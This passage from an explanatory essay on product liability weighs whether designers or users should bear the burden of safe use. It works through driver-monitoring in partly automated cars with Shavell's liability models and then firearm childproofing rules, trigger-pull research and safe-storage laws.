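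The same reasoning applies to other products. If people make a certain mistake at a predictable rate, the maker knows it, and an affordable design change would reduce the harm, the maker should make the change, even if someone else is at fault for each mistake. The case against the maker of a self-steering car can be stronger than Larsen's in one respect. The Corvair's steering shaft made the crash worse but did not cause it, whereas a system that does most of the driving may itself make the driver less attentive.

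### Drivers who stop watching

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020), who have studied how people work with automated systems in aviation and the military, apply this kind of argument to partial automation. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said Huang knew that Autopilot, its system for steering and controlling speed, wasn't perfect, and that the crash could have happened only if he wasn't watching the road. It argued that liability requires a broken promise and that it had broken none.

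Canellas and Haga reply in five steps:

1. A designer can be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer left out. They take this test from the law professor Mark Grady.
2. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine for long periods. Later work found that people who only monitor lose track of what is happening, trust the machine over evidence that it is wrong, and face a sudden rush of work when it fails.
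3. A Level 2 system leaves the driver with this kind of job. The driver must also judge when the system can't cope and take over at once.
4. Crashes like Huang's are the result that this research would lead anyone to expect.
5. The crashes were therefore foreseeable, and the driver was not the only one to blame.

The driver of an automated car has been compared to someone on a two-person team whose teammate has all the instructions. The teammate may stop at any moment without notice, leaving the other person to finish the job and take all the blame if it goes wrong.

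The research behind the second step is strong. The first step is weaker, because Grady's test requires the plaintiff to identify a particular precaution that the designer left out. Canellas and Haga mostly criticize the SAE levels, which they think encourage companies to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human. A court would usually want a specific feature, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking or a lock that keeps the system off on roads it wasn't designed for. Some carmakers already use both. Once a plaintiff names such a feature, the argument has the same structure as *Larsen*.

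Canellas and Haga also draw on the history of aviation, where engineers use "tombstone design" to mean ignoring a defect until it kills someone. In 1989, after several fatal accidents, an airline industry task force questioned the assumption that as much automation as possible is always best. Carmakers have more reason than airlines to expect lapses from the people operating their vehicles, because airlines select and train their pilots and usually put two in a cockpit, while carmakers sell to almost anyone with a license.

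### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when a complex system fails, though they had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. In a 2019 article she discussed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the plant operators and the pilots.

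Operators get blamed partly because their mistakes are easy to see. Anyone can picture a driver looking at a phone, but it takes an expert to explain why the system's design made that likely. Companies can reason this way without being cynical. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how hindsight makes it obvious to producers what the user should have done, and to users what the producer should have done.

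Two experiments reported in Cassandra Burke Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) point the other way. (She is a law professor, and not the Robertson who reworked Peltzman's model.) In one, participants read about a crash in which the driver made a mistake while taking over at the system's request, and they still tended to blame the automation more than the driver. In the other, sitting judges assigned more fault to a self-driving car than to a human driver and awarded higher damages when the self-driving car had caused the crash.

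So juries will not always favor the machine. But the experiment with judges is a limited test of Elish's idea, because the judges were assessing a crash that the car had caused. A moral crumple zone takes effect earlier, when investigators, reporters and lawyers decide which cause to talk about.

### Advertising against the manual

Robertson mainly criticizes carmakers for encouraging drivers to rely on partial automation and then blaming them for doing so. Her clearest example is a 2016 Tesla video that opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged it to show things the system could not yet do. In 2020 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was "very close to level 5 autonomy." Six months later a Tesla lawyer told California regulators that Autopilot and the more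 advanced Full Self-Driving were both Level 2.

Robertson calls the driver's position a double bind because the advertising encourages drivers to relax, while the manual makes them responsible for whatever happens when they do. She concludes that carmakers will often be liable under existing law, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's share of the fault.

The advertising helps an injured person's case. A company that has shown customers a car that seems to drive itself will struggle to argue that their inattention was unforeseeable. The advertising also weakens the warnings, because a driver who has seen the video may treat the instruction to keep watching as a legal formality.

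But companies can answer that such statements are "puffery," sales talk that nobody takes literally, and a driver who never saw the video can't claim that it misled them. The argument is also much weaker against a carmaker that describes its system soberly. That carmaker's drivers may stop paying attention too, since people can come to trust a system that works well for months. So the case for designer responsibility shouldn't rest mainly on marketing.

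### Where the duty stops

Critics of *Larsen* worried that it had no natural limit, since nearly any misuse of a product is foreseeable if someone has already tried it. The judges answered part of this, saying that a carmaker need not build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water."

The Fourth Circuit answered more fully in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974). The driver of a Volkswagen microbus took his eyes off the road to find the gearshift and hit a telephone pole, badly injuring his front-seat passenger, Terri Dreisonstok. The trial judge found the design negligent because he thought the passenger compartment should have survived a 40-mile-an-hour crash, as an ordinary sedan's would have.

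The appeals judges disagreed. They wrote that foreseeability is "not to be equated with duty" and that a maker has to guard only against unreasonable risk, which they assessed much as the risk-utility test does. The microbus had a short front to give its owners a lot of room at a low price, and the evidence suggested that the vehicle protected passengers at least as well as similar ones did. The judges even quoted Nader, who had agreed in a co-written article that a maker can't provide for "every conceivable use."

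A company that foresees a misuse must look for a fix and adopt one that is worth its cost, but foresight alone doesn't oblige it to prevent the misuse. Deciding which fixes are worth their cost still involves a choice of values. *Larsen v. General Motors Corp*, a law-review note on the case of that name, points out that what is "foreseeable enough to impose a duty" depends in the end on policy.

If courts follow *Dreisonstok* and compare a vehicle only with others of its type, a danger that every maker leaves in place may never count as a defect. This is less of a problem for partial automation, because some companies already monitor drivers more closely than others do.

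A company might also say that its product saves more lives than its misuse takes. Robertson quotes an example from the technology writer Brad Templeton in which 90 percent of drivers supervise a system well and become 50 percent safer, while 10 percent supervise it badly and become twice as dangerous. For every 1,000 crashes these drivers would otherwise have had, they have 650. Robertson thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that was significantly safer overall than an ordinary car.

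Even if that prediction is fair, it shouldn't excuse the maker so easily. Suppose a cheap camera turned half the bad supervisors into good ones. Crashes would fall from 650 to 575. The system was already worth having without the camera, but leaving the camera out would still mean 75 more crashes. Juries in design cases usually judge the missing feature rather than the whole product, so a good overall record shouldn't settle the matter.

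Deliberate misuse is a harder case for this view than lapses are. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim of a man who was hurt in a collision with a speeding driver and blamed General Motors for selling a car that could go so fast. Speeding is as foreseeable as any misuse, and a device to limit speed need not cost much. But the limit would apply to every driver, and many people would rather have a legislature make that choice, as Britain's did for mopeds, than a jury.

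Some Tesla owners have hung a weight on the steering wheel to trick the car's sensor into detecting their hands. The first person to try this looks a lot like Wilson Hood, who unscrewed the guards from his saw. But one company sold the weights as "Autopilot Buddy" until NHTSA ordered it to stop in 2018. Once that product was on sale, the carmaker knew that its sensor was easy to fool and could start looking for a better one.

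## The case for dividing the burden

Even if a sensor could always tell when the driver had looked away, the driver would still have to watch the road. In many accidents, the designer and the user can each lower the risk, but neither can remove it alone. People who want to divide the burden of safe use start from that fact, and they disagree mostly about which part each side should carry.

Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider test is less useful here because it puts the whole burden on one party. Steven Shavell notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) that the idea fits accidents that either side could prevent completely by acting alone. If a $300 guard stops every injury on a printing press, making the printers slow down as well would be wasteful. If it stops most injuries but not all, some care from the printers may still be worthwhile.

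### Care on both sides

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds up three costs:

total cost = *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *h*

In a product case, *x* is what the designer spends on precautions, *y* is what precautions cost the user in money or effort, and *h* is the harm an accident does. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either side takes more care. The aim is to minimize the total of both sides' precaution costs and the expected harm from accidents. This may not mean the fewest accidents, because a precaution can cost more than the harm it prevents. In an example from the 2002 work, the total is 15 if neither side takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does, and 11 if both do.

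Here the designer is the injurer and the user is the victim. Without liability rules, each side considers only its own costs, not the total. Liability rules change what each side pays. Under "strict liability" in the model, the designer pays for every accident. This goes further than American product law, which requires the plaintiff to prove a defect.

If designers are not liable, users bear their own losses and have good reason to be careful. Designers have reason to make a product safer only if buyers can see that it is safer and will pay more for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews the theory, reports that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further makers' care tends to fall short.

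Under strict liability, the designer takes care because it pays for every accident, but a user who expects full compensation has no financial reason to be careful.

Under a negligence rule, the designer pays for losses only if it took less than reasonable care. The designer therefore takes reasonable care, and users are careful too because they bear the remaining losses.

Strict liability with a defense of user fault also encourages both users and designers to prevent accidents. Users can collect damages only if they were careful, which gives them a reason to be careful. The designer must pay for the accidents that still happen, so it tries to prevent them.

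If courts judge care correctly, these last two rules work equally well in the model. Under either rule, one side bears the whole loss from an accident but both sides still take precautions, so a rule can divide the duty to prevent harm without dividing the loss. But courts often can't judge care correctly. In Shavell's example of a lawn mower that throws up stones, a court would have to decide whether users should wear safety glasses, and then find out whether this user had tried to steer around the stones.

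### How much people use the product

People can be careful every time they use a product and still cause too many accidents by using it too much. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separates care from the level of activity, such as the miles someone drives or the units a company sells. Courts rarely ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk to other people, and they do not find a company negligent for making too many cars.

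In an example from his 2002 work, a product costs 10 to make and 2 more to make safer, and it still causes an average of 3 in harm to strangers. Under negligence, a careful maker doesn't pay for that harm, so competition brings the price down to 12. Someone who values the product at 13 buys it, although it costs society 15. Under strict liability, the price is 15 and that person doesn't buy it.

Under strict liability with a defense of user fault, users have too little reason to limit how much they use a product. The owner of a power mower who expects compensation for any accident, provided he was careful, has no reason to mow less often. He paid for the risk once, in the price, and pays nothing more for it each time he mows. A driver who runs partial automation for 20,000 miles a year would likewise pay the same for the risk as one who uses it on a few trips.

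Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. He called the choice between the rules "the lesser of two evils." The choice depends on whose activity matters more. If a product is dangerous even when used carefully, it is more important to make its price reflect the harm. If the risk depends mostly on how often the owner uses the product, there is more reason to leave the loss with the owner.

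Shavell mentions a way to make both sides face the full cost of the harm, which is for the injurer to pay the state while victims bear their own losses. Injured people would then receive no compensation from the company.

### What a driver monitor is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. An accident in a partly automated car does $1,000,000 of harm. Driver monitoring costs the maker $200 per car, and staying attentive over the car's life takes effort the driver values at $300.

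| Monitor | Driver | Chance of an accident over the car's life | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Inattentive | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| No | Attentive | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $300 | $800 |
| Yes | Inattentive | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Yes | Attentive | 1 in 2,500 | $400 | $500 | $900 |

The cheapest combination is an attentive driver in a car without a monitor. The monitor would cost $200 and prevent $100 of harm for that driver, so it would not be worth buying if everyone were attentive.

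For a driver who won't pay attention, the monitor cuts the total cost from $2,000 to $1,200. The maker usually can't tell which buyers those will be, so it has to fit the monitor in every car or in none. If one driver in nine is inattentive, the $800 saved on that driver exactly offsets the $100 wasted on each of the other eight. If more than one in nine stays inattentive regardless of the law, the monitor is worth fitting in every car.

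The share of inattentive drivers needed to justify fitting a monitor rises with its price. A monitor costing less than $100 would be worth fitting even if every driver were attentive, while one costing $300 would be worth fitting only if more than two in nine drivers were inattentive.

The liability rules give different results once some drivers don't respond to them. Suppose that only the driver can get hurt, that buyers can't tell which cars have a good monitor, and that drivers who do respond care only about money. The average total cost per car is then:

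| Rule | Every driver responds to the rule | One driver in five stays inattentive regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $800 | $1,040 |
| Strict liability, no defense | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Negligence | $800 | $960 |
| Strict liability with a defense of user fault | $800 | $1,040 |

When one driver in five is inattentive, the monitor is worth fitting. But a defense of user fault gives the maker a reason to leave it out, because the maker then pays only for accidents to attentive drivers, and the monitor mostly helps inattentive ones. Negligence does better if the court counts inattentive drivers when it decides what a reasonable maker would have fitted. If the court assumed that everyone obeyed the manual, the result would also be $1,040.

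Strict liability looks worst because the example assumes, least realistically, that compensation takes away drivers' reason to watch the road. Shavell notes that victims still have a reason to take care when money can't make up for the harm, as with a serious injury. If fear of a crash keeps the other four drivers attentive, strict liability also brings the average down to $960. Drivers' fear of being hurt does less to protect cyclists, so drivers need some liability for the people they might hit.

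Much of the dispute over whether users or designers should bear the burden is therefore about how many users will take care when they are held responsible. Someone who thinks nearly all drivers will watch the road if a crash would be their own fault and at their own expense should regard the $200 monitor as a waste of money, but someone who thinks a fifth of them won't should want it in every car, even if they agree that those drivers are to blame.

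### Drivers no rule can reach

The number isn't zero, partly because nobody fully controls their own attention. Shavell distinguishes a driver's general habit of attention, which the driver can choose, from the driver's care at a given instant, which a sneeze or lapse can disrupt. The law can influence the habit, but courts usually see only the care taken at that instant. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, notes that drivers tend to watch the road less when a system assists them and that the attention needed to take over in time varies greatly between people.

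Lawsuits may also do little to change the behavior of drivers who could respond to them. About half of American injury litigation concerns car accidents, according to Shavell, yet people probably drive safely mainly because they fear injury or criminal charges. He says much of this litigation could be a waste, though he doesn't claim to know that it is.

The inattentive share can also depend on the design. In the example, paying attention leaves a driver $1,200 better off without a monitor but only $300 better off with one. A driver who finds watching the road unusually tiring, and puts the cost at $700, would therefore pay attention without a monitor but not with one. This is an example of Peltzman's risk compensation. A maker that counts only today's inattentive drivers will overestimate its monitor's benefit, unless the monitor also makes inattention harder, for example by shutting the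 system off.

### Splitting the bill

Most American states already divide losses between the parties through comparative fault. The percentages that juries assign matter in practice because some people will be careless. They don't matter in Shavell's model, where everyone takes due care and so no case arises in which both sides were careless.

The chief weakness of comparative fault is that it can give the maker too little reason to fix the design. With one driver in five inattentive, monitors for a million cars cost $200 million and prevent 280 accidents, 80 to attentive drivers and 200 to inattentive ones. If each accident costs $1 million, the monitors are worth buying. But suppose every victim sues and wins, and juries put 67 percent of the blame on inattentive drivers, as a Florida jury did in the Benavides case against Tesla. The maker then pays $80 million for the attentive drivers'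 accidents and $66 million for the rest. It saves $54 million by leaving the monitors out, and leaving them out would stay cheaper until juries gave it more than 60 percent of the blame for the inattentive drivers' accidents. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but only in the worst cases.

There is also no agreed way to work out the percentages. In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2020) modeled crashes between fully self-driving cars and cars with human drivers. They found that an earlier formula could make the more careful party pay more when both had done better than the legal standard. In their simulations, human drivers could become less careful when the roads seemed safer, and they concluded that a well-chosen split was crucial. They left out Level 2 cars, whose makers and drivers most often dispute the split, because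 modeling them would take a deep understanding of how people and machines interact.

### Training and licensing

A government could try to reduce the number of careless users instead of protecting them. Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal (2025), in *Certified to Drive*, ask American states to do this for partly automated cars. They want official short videos and documents about what the systems can't do, with quizzes to test understanding, and a mandatory course, with classroom and hands-on parts, that ends in a certificate. Their model is the federal training rule for new commercial drivers. Drivers would have to recertify every few years or after a major update to the system, and insurers could offer discounts to certified drivers or refuse to cover anyone without a certificate. In 37 states, insurers already have to give discounts for approved defensive driving courses.

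Effective training could be better than a monitor. In the example, a course that cut the inattentive share from one in five to one in ten would lower the average total to $920 without a monitor, compared with $960 for a monitor and no course. But the course would have to cost less than $40 per car, including the driver's time. That is hard to imagine for any course with a hands-on part, even if drivers carried the lesson over to their next car.

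Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the practical obstacles. States would have to pay for the program and enforce it, rural drivers might struggle to reach a course, some people would resent it, and the technology would keep changing. A more basic weakness is that a course teaches people about the danger, while many accidents come from lapses by people who already know it. Mukherjee and colleagues give no figures showing that trained drivers of these cars crash less. One study they cite found that demonstration drives increased both people's knowledge of the technology and their trust in it, and too much trust is part of the problem.

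A license can also keep out people who fail the test, which training alone can't do. Such screening makes more sense when the people who cause the harm are few and easy to identify. Inattentive drivers are harder to screen out, since hardly anyone looks at a phone during a driving test.

### Safety rules in place of lawsuits

A regulator could require the monitor in every new car and leave drivers responsible for the rest. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice between rules and lawsuits depends on whether the regulator or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it does, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A bar with few assets may have little to lose from a multimillion-dollar verdict, so a rule may influence it more than a lawsuit would. A large carmaker can pay and knows its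 cars better than any agency does, which favors lawsuits.

The chief weakness of regulation is that the regulator has to know in advance which precautions are worth requiring. If only one driver in twenty were inattentive, a rule requiring the $200 monitor would waste an average of $55 per car. Regulators can also be late. The federal rule on child-resistant utility lighters came out in December 1999, more than a year after the fire that killed Jillian Calles, and it covered only lighters made or imported after December 22, 2000.

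In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Regulators don't know enough to set every precaution, and lawsuits deter too little when victims don't sue or companies can't pay. For example, a rule might require some form of driver monitoring, and a jury could still decide whether a particular maker's sensor was too easy to fool.

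### Paying without asking who was at fault

No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund or insurance policy without deciding who was to blame. Workers' compensation is the oldest large example in the United States. Employers pay premiums, and injured employees collect but generally can't sue their employer in return. New Zealand has covered nearly all accidental injuries this way since 1974. After lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, Congress created a fund in 1986 for children injured by vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose.

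Dividing the burden without deciding who was at fault appeals most to people who care more about paying victims than about assigning blame, because it avoids most of the legal costs. It also fits accidents in which both sides did something wrong and a jury would have to guess at each side's share of the fault.

The chief weakness of a fund is that it can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. In the example with one inattentive driver in five, accidents cost an average of $800 per car without a monitor and $520 with one. If the fund charged each maker for the accidents in its own cars, fitting the monitor would cut the maker's cost from $800 to $720, including $200 for the monitor, so the maker would fit it. If the fund charged every maker the same amount per car, one company's monitor would mostly reduce its competitors' bills. Charging each maker by its own record solves that problem,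 but then the maker also pays for the driver who hung a weight on the steering wheel, as do careful buyers through the maker's prices.

Private insurance, like a fund, can pay victims quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which is about harm from AI systems, argues that private insurance, which already covers car accidents and medical bills, handles unexpected losses more efficiently than making companies liable without fault. That works for people who have enough insurance. A cyclist without disability cover would get at most her hospital bill paid, and nothing for the years she couldn't work.

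## Firearms: rules on how much force it takes to load and fire a gun

The driver-monitor example used invented figures, but some real ones exist for guns. Researchers have measured how hard small children and their mothers can pull a trigger, and Massachusetts's rules for gun sellers include a ten-pound trigger pull. A stiffer trigger is about the simplest way to make a dangerous product harder to misuse, but it also makes every shot harder for careful users.

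### Trigger pull and loading force

Trigger pull is the force, in pounds, needed to pull a gun's trigger until it fires. On a double-action revolver, a single pull cocks the hammer and then drops it, which usually takes 10 to 12 pounds. If the owner first cocks the hammer with a thumb, the pull takes only 3 or 4 pounds. Most pistols sold today take about 5 to 7 pounds.

Loading force is the force needed to move a cartridge into the chamber, where the gun can fire it. On most pistols, the owner does this by pulling back the slide against a stiff spring, which often takes 15 pounds of force or more. A revolver has no slide to pull, so the owner just swings out the cylinder and drops the cartridges in.

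A stiff slide protects a toddler only if the owner keeps the chamber empty. Many people who own a pistol for self-defense keep a round chambered, so a child wouldn't need to work the slide to fire it. Under the Massachusetts rule, a gun must meet the standard when it is "ready to fire," so a stiff slide doesn't help a pistol pass. Neither that rule nor California's law on handgun design sets a loading force, and buyers have mostly wanted slides that take less force. Smith & Wesson sells a line of "EZ" pistols for people who struggle with the slide. The comparison between children and adults therefore has to rest on trigger pull.

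### The Massachusetts rule

Section 16.05 of the Massachusetts Attorney General's *940 CMR 16.00* (1999) makes it an unfair trade practice to sell a handgun without a mechanism that "effectively precludes an average five year old child from operating" it. A maker can meet the rule by raising the trigger pull to at least ten pounds, making the firing mechanism too big for a five-year-old's hands, or requiring several motions to fire. The rule exempts guns whose owner can lower the hammer into a deactivated position. Pistols that load from a magazine also need either an indicator showing when a round is in the chamber or a device that prevents firing once the magazine is out.

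The rule applies to manufacturers, wholesalers and dealers, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, but it has large gaps. It exempts people who sell fewer than five handguns a year and sales to the police. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Enforcement Notice*, the childproofing requirement doesn't apply to guns made on or before October 21, 1998. The state keeps a roster of handguns that have passed laboratory tests, but those tests don't cover childproofing, and the notice tells dealers who are unsure about a model to ask its manufacturer. Smith & Wesson has sold Massachusetts versions of some pistols with ten-pound triggers, but buyers can undo this protection by fitting parts that lighten the pull.

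### What children and their mothers can pull

Two years before Massachusetts issued the rule, Naureckas, Galanter and colleagues (1995) tested the idea behind it in *Children's and Women's Ability to Fire Handguns*. Over eight weeks, they recruited healthy children and their mothers at four pediatric practices in the Chicago area, along with siblings of emergency department patients. Each person pulled as hard as they could with one index finger and then with two. The researchers also collected the trigger settings of 64 handguns on the market.

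| Age | Share who could pull at least 10 pounds with two fingers |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 25% |
| 5 to 6 | 70% |
| 7 to 8 | 90% |

The comparison used the mothers' one-finger pull, and their fifth percentile was ten pounds, so about one mother in twenty could not pull that much. It is reasonable to allow the children two fingers and the mothers one, because an adult needs the other fingers to hold the gun steady and aim, while a child playing with a pistol doesn't care where it points. Small children sometimes turn a gun around and push the trigger with their thumbs, which may give them more force than the test measured.

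If 70 percent of five- and six-year-olds can pull a ten-pound trigger, the average five-year-old probably can too, so the Massachusetts rule's first example of a childproof mechanism probably fails the rule's own standard. The federal rule for cigarette lighters requires a design that stops at least 85 percent of a test panel of children aged 42 to 51 months. The ten-pound pull stopped 75 percent of three- and four-year-olds. The ages and methods don't match exactly, but a lighter that stopped only 75 percent would probably fail.

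A ten-pound trigger pull still offers some protection. Of the 64 handguns, 40 needed less than five pounds of force to fire and another 19 needed between five and ten. Doubling the trigger pull of a typical pistol would make it too hard to fire for most three-year-olds, who are the least able to understand what a gun does.

A maker could make the trigger heavier, but each added pound would shut out more women as well as more children. Most of the mothers in the study were young enough to have small children. Women in their seventies and people with arthritis would probably do worse, and they may have some of the strongest reasons to want a gun, since they can't rely on their strength in a fight. Naureckas and colleagues concluded that the overlap in strength between children and women limits what heavier triggers can do.

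Being able to pull a trigger once also doesn't mean that a person can shoot well with it. *Grip performance* measured the grip strength of 86 male and 32 female police officers before their annual pistol test, which they took with triggers of 8 to 12 pounds. Grip strength significantly affected whether these trained officers passed. Kliem reports in *New study* that the researchers urged police agencies to look at pistols with lighter triggers.

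Heavy triggers may also endanger bystanders. New York City's police department fitted its pistols with 12-pound triggers for decades to prevent accidental shots. In 2012 two of its officers shot an armed man outside the Empire State Building and also wounded nine bystanders. Some firearms trainers blamed the triggers, though two officers firing quickly on a crowded sidewalk might have missed with any gun. The department began giving recruits lighter triggers in 2021.

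This evidence counts against heavy triggers much more than against childproofing. Hand size distinguishes a six-year-old from a weak adult much better than strength does. In the 1880s Smith & Wesson brought out a revolver that fired only if the shooter squeezed a bar on the back of the grip while pulling the trigger, and told buyers that no ordinary child under eight could fire it. A small hand has trouble reaching both parts at once, while an adult squeezes the bar just by holding the gun. The company sold about half a million of these revolvers. The Massachusetts rule allows designs of this kind, so the ten-pound trigger is the weakest of its examples.

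### How many deaths a better design could prevent

The federal study that preceded the Massachusetts rule was *Accidental Shootings* (1991), by the General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Brief of the Defendants-Appellees* (2023) cites it as part of the background to the rule. GAO investigators picked 110 counties and independent cities at random and found 107 accidental gun deaths there in 1988 and 1989. They read the files of coroners, medical examiners and police, and asked whether either of two devices would have prevented each death.

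The first device was a childproof safety that locks by itself. Experts in child injuries had told the investigators that it could be relied on only up to about age six, so the investigators counted every death in which the shooter was younger than that. There were nine, or 8 percent of the total. In one, two brothers aged one and a half and three and a half found a .38 under their father's pillow, and the younger boy was killed.

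The second was an indicator that shows whether the gun is loaded. The investigators counted 25 deaths, or 23 percent, in which the shooter believed the gun was empty. In one case, a 15-year-old took the magazine out of his father's pistol and pointed the gun at his 11-year-old sister as a joke, but a round was still in the chamber.

Neither device could have prevented 52 of the remaining deaths, and the files on another 21 had too little information to judge. The 52 included cases where a hunter mistook a friend for a deer or a gun went off when someone dropped it. Neither device would stop a gun from firing when nobody pulls the trigger, as owners have alleged Sig Sauer's P320 pistol does.

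The estimates, scaled up to the 1,501 accidental gun deaths in 1988, are that childproofing would have prevented about 113 deaths, give or take 64, and loading indicators about 345, give or take 99. Preventing injuries would add to the benefit. Police files in ten cities recorded 527 accidental gun injuries and 5 deaths, though the cities weren't a random sample.

GAO's investigators also found that 90 of the 107 deaths involved a clear violation of good gun handling. Ten happened during games of Russian roulette. The 90 deaths could support leaving the burden on users, and the 34 that a device might have stopped could support shifting it to designers, but the two groups overlap. For example, the father who kept a loaded pistol under his pillow was careless, but a childproof safety might still have saved his son.

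The estimates are probably too high, however. The childproofing figure is based on a device that stops every child under six, which a ten-pound trigger plainly would not do. The loading-indicator figure is right only if the shooter would have looked at the indicator and understood it. An indicator is a warning, with the weaknesses that Howard Latin described, and many of the shooters in these cases were teenagers handling somebody else's gun. A device that disables a pistol when the magazine is out works more like a guard, and would have saved the 11-year-old even if her brother had noticed nothing.

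GAO also assumed that every gun in the country would have the devices and that owners would behave as before. In 1991 Americans owned some 200 million guns and makers produced about 4 million a year, so a rule for new guns would have covered about 2 percent of the country's guns in its first year. If new guns caused accidents at the same rate as old ones, the rule would have prevented two of the 113 deaths. The number of deaths prevented each year would grow slowly, because guns last for generations.

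The assumption about owners' behavior raises Peltzman's question again, since a parent who believes a pistol is childproof might stop locking it up. Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps on aspirin had not measurably reduced child poisonings, partly because parents became less careful and partly because some left the caps off when they were awkward to use. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, found in 1996 that safety caps on prescription drugs had cut children's deaths from swallowing them by about 45 percent. Some children may still have died because their parents became less careful, but the caps saved many more.

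Jon Vernick of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues did a similar count in 2003, using 117 accidental or unexplained gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee County, Wisconsin. They also considered personalized guns, which fire only for an authorized user. They judged that personalization could have prevented 37 percent of the deaths, loading indicators 20 percent and magazine devices 4 percent. At least one of the three could have prevented 44 percent, which is less than the sum because some deaths were preventable in more than one way.

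Personalization does best because it doesn't depend on a child's strength or on anyone noticing a signal, so it can stop a 14-year-old and shouldn't hinder a weak adult. It might also prevent some teenage suicides and some shootings with stolen guns, which neither count included. That matters because accidents made up only 5 percent of American gun deaths when GAO did its study. But the pistol that Biofire, a Colorado company, brought out, which unlocks by fingerprint or face, was priced at about $1,500, roughly three times as much as an ordinary one, and a buyer who wants a gun for emergencies has good reason to worry that the lock might fail in one.

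Accidental gun deaths have since fallen to about 500 a year, without any national design rule. If GAO's 8 percent still held, childproofing every gun in the country would now prevent about 40 deaths a year. That is a small share of all gun deaths, but regulators often act on much smaller hazards. Preventing 40 deaths a year would probably justify a grip that an adult hardly notices, but it wouldn't justify a trigger that one woman in twenty can't pull.

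### Making owners lock guns away

A state can put the duty on the owner instead. In 1989 Florida became the first state to make an adult criminally liable when a child gets hold of a carelessly stored gun and hurts someone, and other states followed.

*State gun safe storage laws and child mortality due to firearms* (1997) compared child gun deaths before and after states' safe storage laws took effect, using data from 1979 through 1994 and adjusting for national trends. In the 12 states where the laws had been in force for at least a year, accidental gun deaths among children under 15 were 23 percent lower than expected without the laws. Gun suicides and homicides fell slightly, but those declines could have been due to chance. Accidental shootings killed 277 children under 15 in 1988, so a 23 percent reduction nationwide would have prevented about 64 deaths that year.

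Daniel Webster and Marc Starnes reexamined the question in 2000 with 15 states and more years of data. They found a 51 percent drop in these deaths in Florida and no significant effect in the other 14 states combined. Florida's law was the first, allowed felony charges and got a lot of publicity, and the state had started with a high rate of these deaths. Any of these factors, or chance, might explain the difference. Later findings have been more favorable to the laws. RAND, a research institute that reviews studies of gun policy, gives its top rating to the evidence that the laws reduce accidental shootings and gun suicides among young people.

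Storage laws apply to every gun people already own, and they protect older children, who are strong enough to pull any trigger. But they rely on the same owners whose carelessness is the problem. In a 2015 national survey, Deborah Azrael and her colleagues estimated that 4.6 million American children lived in a home with a loaded, unlocked gun. Prosecutors can act only after a child has got hold of the gun, and the person they would charge is often the dead child's parent. Few penalties could deter a parent more than the risk of losing a child, so if the laws work, it may be mostly by reminding people to lock up their guns.

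Massachusetts has a storage law and a childproofing rule, and it licenses gun owners. It has one of the lowest gun death rates in the country, but with so many laws in force at once, nobody can credit the childproofing rule in particular.

### Why no federal agency can set a standard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission would be the natural body to weigh grip safeties against heavy triggers, but Congress left firearms and ammunition out of the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972, though the Commission can take action over BB guns. The Commission did that sort of work for lighters, and its staff later estimated that the lighter standard had cut fires started by children under five by 58 percent, which is good evidence that a well-chosen design rule can work.

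Two years later a Chicago group petitioned the Commission under a different statute to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance. The Commission said it had no authority, but a federal judge ordered it to consider the petition. In 1976 Congress responded by forbidding the Commission to restrict the making or sale of firearms or ammunition.

Supporters of the exemption fear that an agency with power over gun safety would use it to ban guns, and the bullet petition shows that some people wanted that. But Congress could have forbidden bans and still allowed standards for triggers and safeties. In 1991, GAO recommended that Congress give the Commission authority over the risk of injury from guns, but it now lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

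No other federal agency has filled the gap. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, says lawsuits are the only protection people have from defective guns. However, Massachusetts and a few other states have their own design rules.

### The constitutional challenge

Those state rules may not last. In June 2021 four individuals, a gun shop and the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, sued under the Second Amendment to strike down the state's handgun roster and the attorney general's regulations. One of the four, Stefano Granata, wanted to buy pistols that dealers in the state couldn't sell him, including a current Glock 19 to carry.

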